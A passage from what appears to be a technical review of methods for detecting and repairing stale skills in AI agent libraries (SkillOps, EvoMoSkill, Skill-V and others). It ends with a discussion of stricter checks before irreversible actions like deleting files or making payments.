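*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) scores every skill on five things: how often it has been useful, whether it duplicates another skill, whether its output suits the skills that use it, how often it fails, and whether it has a test of its own. It then applies fixed rules to the scores. It repairs a skill that fails too often, and retires one that is seldom useful if the library holds a duplicate.

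One pass of this maintenance over 2,000 skills took nine model calls and cost about a quarter of a cent. When Song and colleagues cleaned the libraries of seven existing agents, success on household tasks rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points, a gain small enough that chance could explain much of it. In their own agent, removing the retirement rule lowered success from 79.5% to 73.2%, and removing the repair rule lowered it to 55.9%.

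These results provide little evidence about skills that go stale naturally. The researchers made the stale skills artificially, for example by rewriting references to old software versions, and scored the agents' plans against a fixed answer key. The rules also suit damaged files better than changed circumstances. A repair restores missing parts from a matching copy in the library, but a copy of the refund skill would contain the same outdated limit. A popular stale skill with no duplicate would never meet the condition for retirement.

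*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) retires a specialised skill when its success on a fixed set of tasks stays well below its level when the skill entered the library. Repeating the same tasks is sound because it rules out harder tasks as the cause of a fall in success. But the tests can reveal a change in the world only if they run against the live service. If the shop changed its refund limit, for example, a skill that uses the old limit could still pass every task on a test copy of the system that hadn't been updated.

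EvoMoSkill also guards against bad repairs. It runs the old and new versions of a skill several times on the same tasks, and compares the new version with the old one's long-term record as well:

$$\Delta^{\text{hist}}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{R}\tilde y_{i,r}-R\,p_i\Big)$$

$R$ is the number of runs per task, $\tilde y_{i,r}$ is 1 if the new version succeeds on run $r$ of task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the old version's past success rate on that task. Suppose the old version usually succeeds 80% of the time, but today it succeeds on only one of four runs, while the new version succeeds on three. The old version would normally have had 3.2 successes, so $\Delta^{\text{hist}}$ is $3 - 3.2 = -0.2$ and the system rejects the change, even though the new version had two more successes today.

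Other checks reject an edit if it breaks too many tasks that used to work. Removing the limit on such breakages during training lowered final scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 6.4 points on average. These figures are for repairs. The main experiments don't test retiring skills by itself, and they don't change the environment after a skill enters the library.

A rule that protects past results can delay the right repair. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a test of whether an agent has followed it properly. If the test approves a run that failed, or rejects one that succeeded, the system proposes a revised test, which it accepts only if the new test does no worse on a store of past runs.

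That works well for a skill whose limits were wrong from the start, which is the problem Ma and colleagues set out to solve. But if the refund limit falls from $100 to $50, the stored runs will still include $80 refunds that succeeded under the old limit. A revised test that rejects $80 refunds would conflict with those runs, so the system would reject the test until the old runs had left the store. When a change is announced, the system should therefore also delete the runs collected before it.

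All these systems work only after some harm has happened and something has recorded it as a failure. Read-back has a similar weakness, since it repaired most of the faulty calendar entries but only after the agent had written them.

### What each method catches, misses and costs

| Method | What triggers it | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on the tool list | 24 hours pass, or the servers' files change | Other changes within the 24 hours | Renewing lists that are still correct |
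| Time-aware answer cache | The question's wording and period | Changed answers to questions that seem timeless; mix-ups between machines | About 2 seconds extra when it finds no answer |
| Staleness score | The total of age and visible change reaches 0.6 | One decisive change among many small ones; anything out of sight | Comparing states, and new plans |
| PlanFence | A recorded input has a new version | Inputs nobody declared; changes after the check | 0.14–0.24 seconds per action, and logging every input |
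| SkillGuard | A dependency no longer holds | Changes with no readable source; 10 of 22 stale skills in the live study | A model has to read each skill |
| SKILL.nb | A page fails the check before or after a step | New rules behind an unchanged page | Writing and maintaining checks |
| SkillOps | Failures, duplicates and missing tests | Stale skills that seem to succeed | Almost nothing |
| EvoMoSkill | A lasting fall in success on fixed tasks | Changes that those tasks don't touch | Many repeated runs |
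| Skill-V | A skill's own test disagrees with the outcome | Errors that the outcome measure doesn't count | Evaluating revisions against past runs |

Nobody has run these methods on the same changes, so the table can't show which is best. They miss different enough things that combining them makes sense. PlanFence could check the records that an application supplies, SkillGuard could check the premises written only in a skill's text, and a time limit could catch some of what both miss. The combination would miss more than multiplying the miss rates suggests, because all three methods are likely to miss a premise that nobody wrote down.

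### Stricter checks for actions that cannot be undone

When a mistake is very expensive, even a check that easily pays for itself may not be enough. Suppose that one in every thousand times an agent reuses a decision, the decision is stale and using it destroys records worth $10,000. A one-cent check that catches half of these cases prevents an average loss of $5 per use but still leaves another $5.

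SkillGuard raises no alarm about an assumption it can't test, which is sensible for a tool that has to avoid swamping people with warnings. PlanFence blocks the action when evidence is missing. An agent should do the same before an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting files, because a day's delay is usually much less harmful than losing the only copy.

The timing of the check matters too. During PlanFence's live tests with continuing changes, one action went ahead although an input had changed between the check and the recorded effect. The paper recommends extra safeguards for consequential actions, including a direct link between check and action where necessary. The safest place for this link is in the service that carries out the action. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment with withdrawn permissions, the service ran a check at the moment of each change and blocked every unauthorised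 one.

Another option is to make the action reversible for a while. A payment can wait an hour before it leaves the account, and deleted files can sit in a holding area for a month. This gives methods that depend on results time to work. However, files in a holding area on the office disk still take up the space that the backup routine was supposed to free.

Strict checks on every action would be a mistake, because agents would stop constantly and people would start approving requests without reading them. The list of protected actions should be short and based on the type of action: deleting, paying, publishing, sending data outside the company, or granting access. It shouldn't depend on a note in the skill about whether the action can be undone, because that can change. When the agent first stored the backup routine, its deletions were reversible because the rented server held a second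 copy. They became irreversible when the company moved that copy, so a "safe to undo" label would have been out of date, like the rest of the routine.
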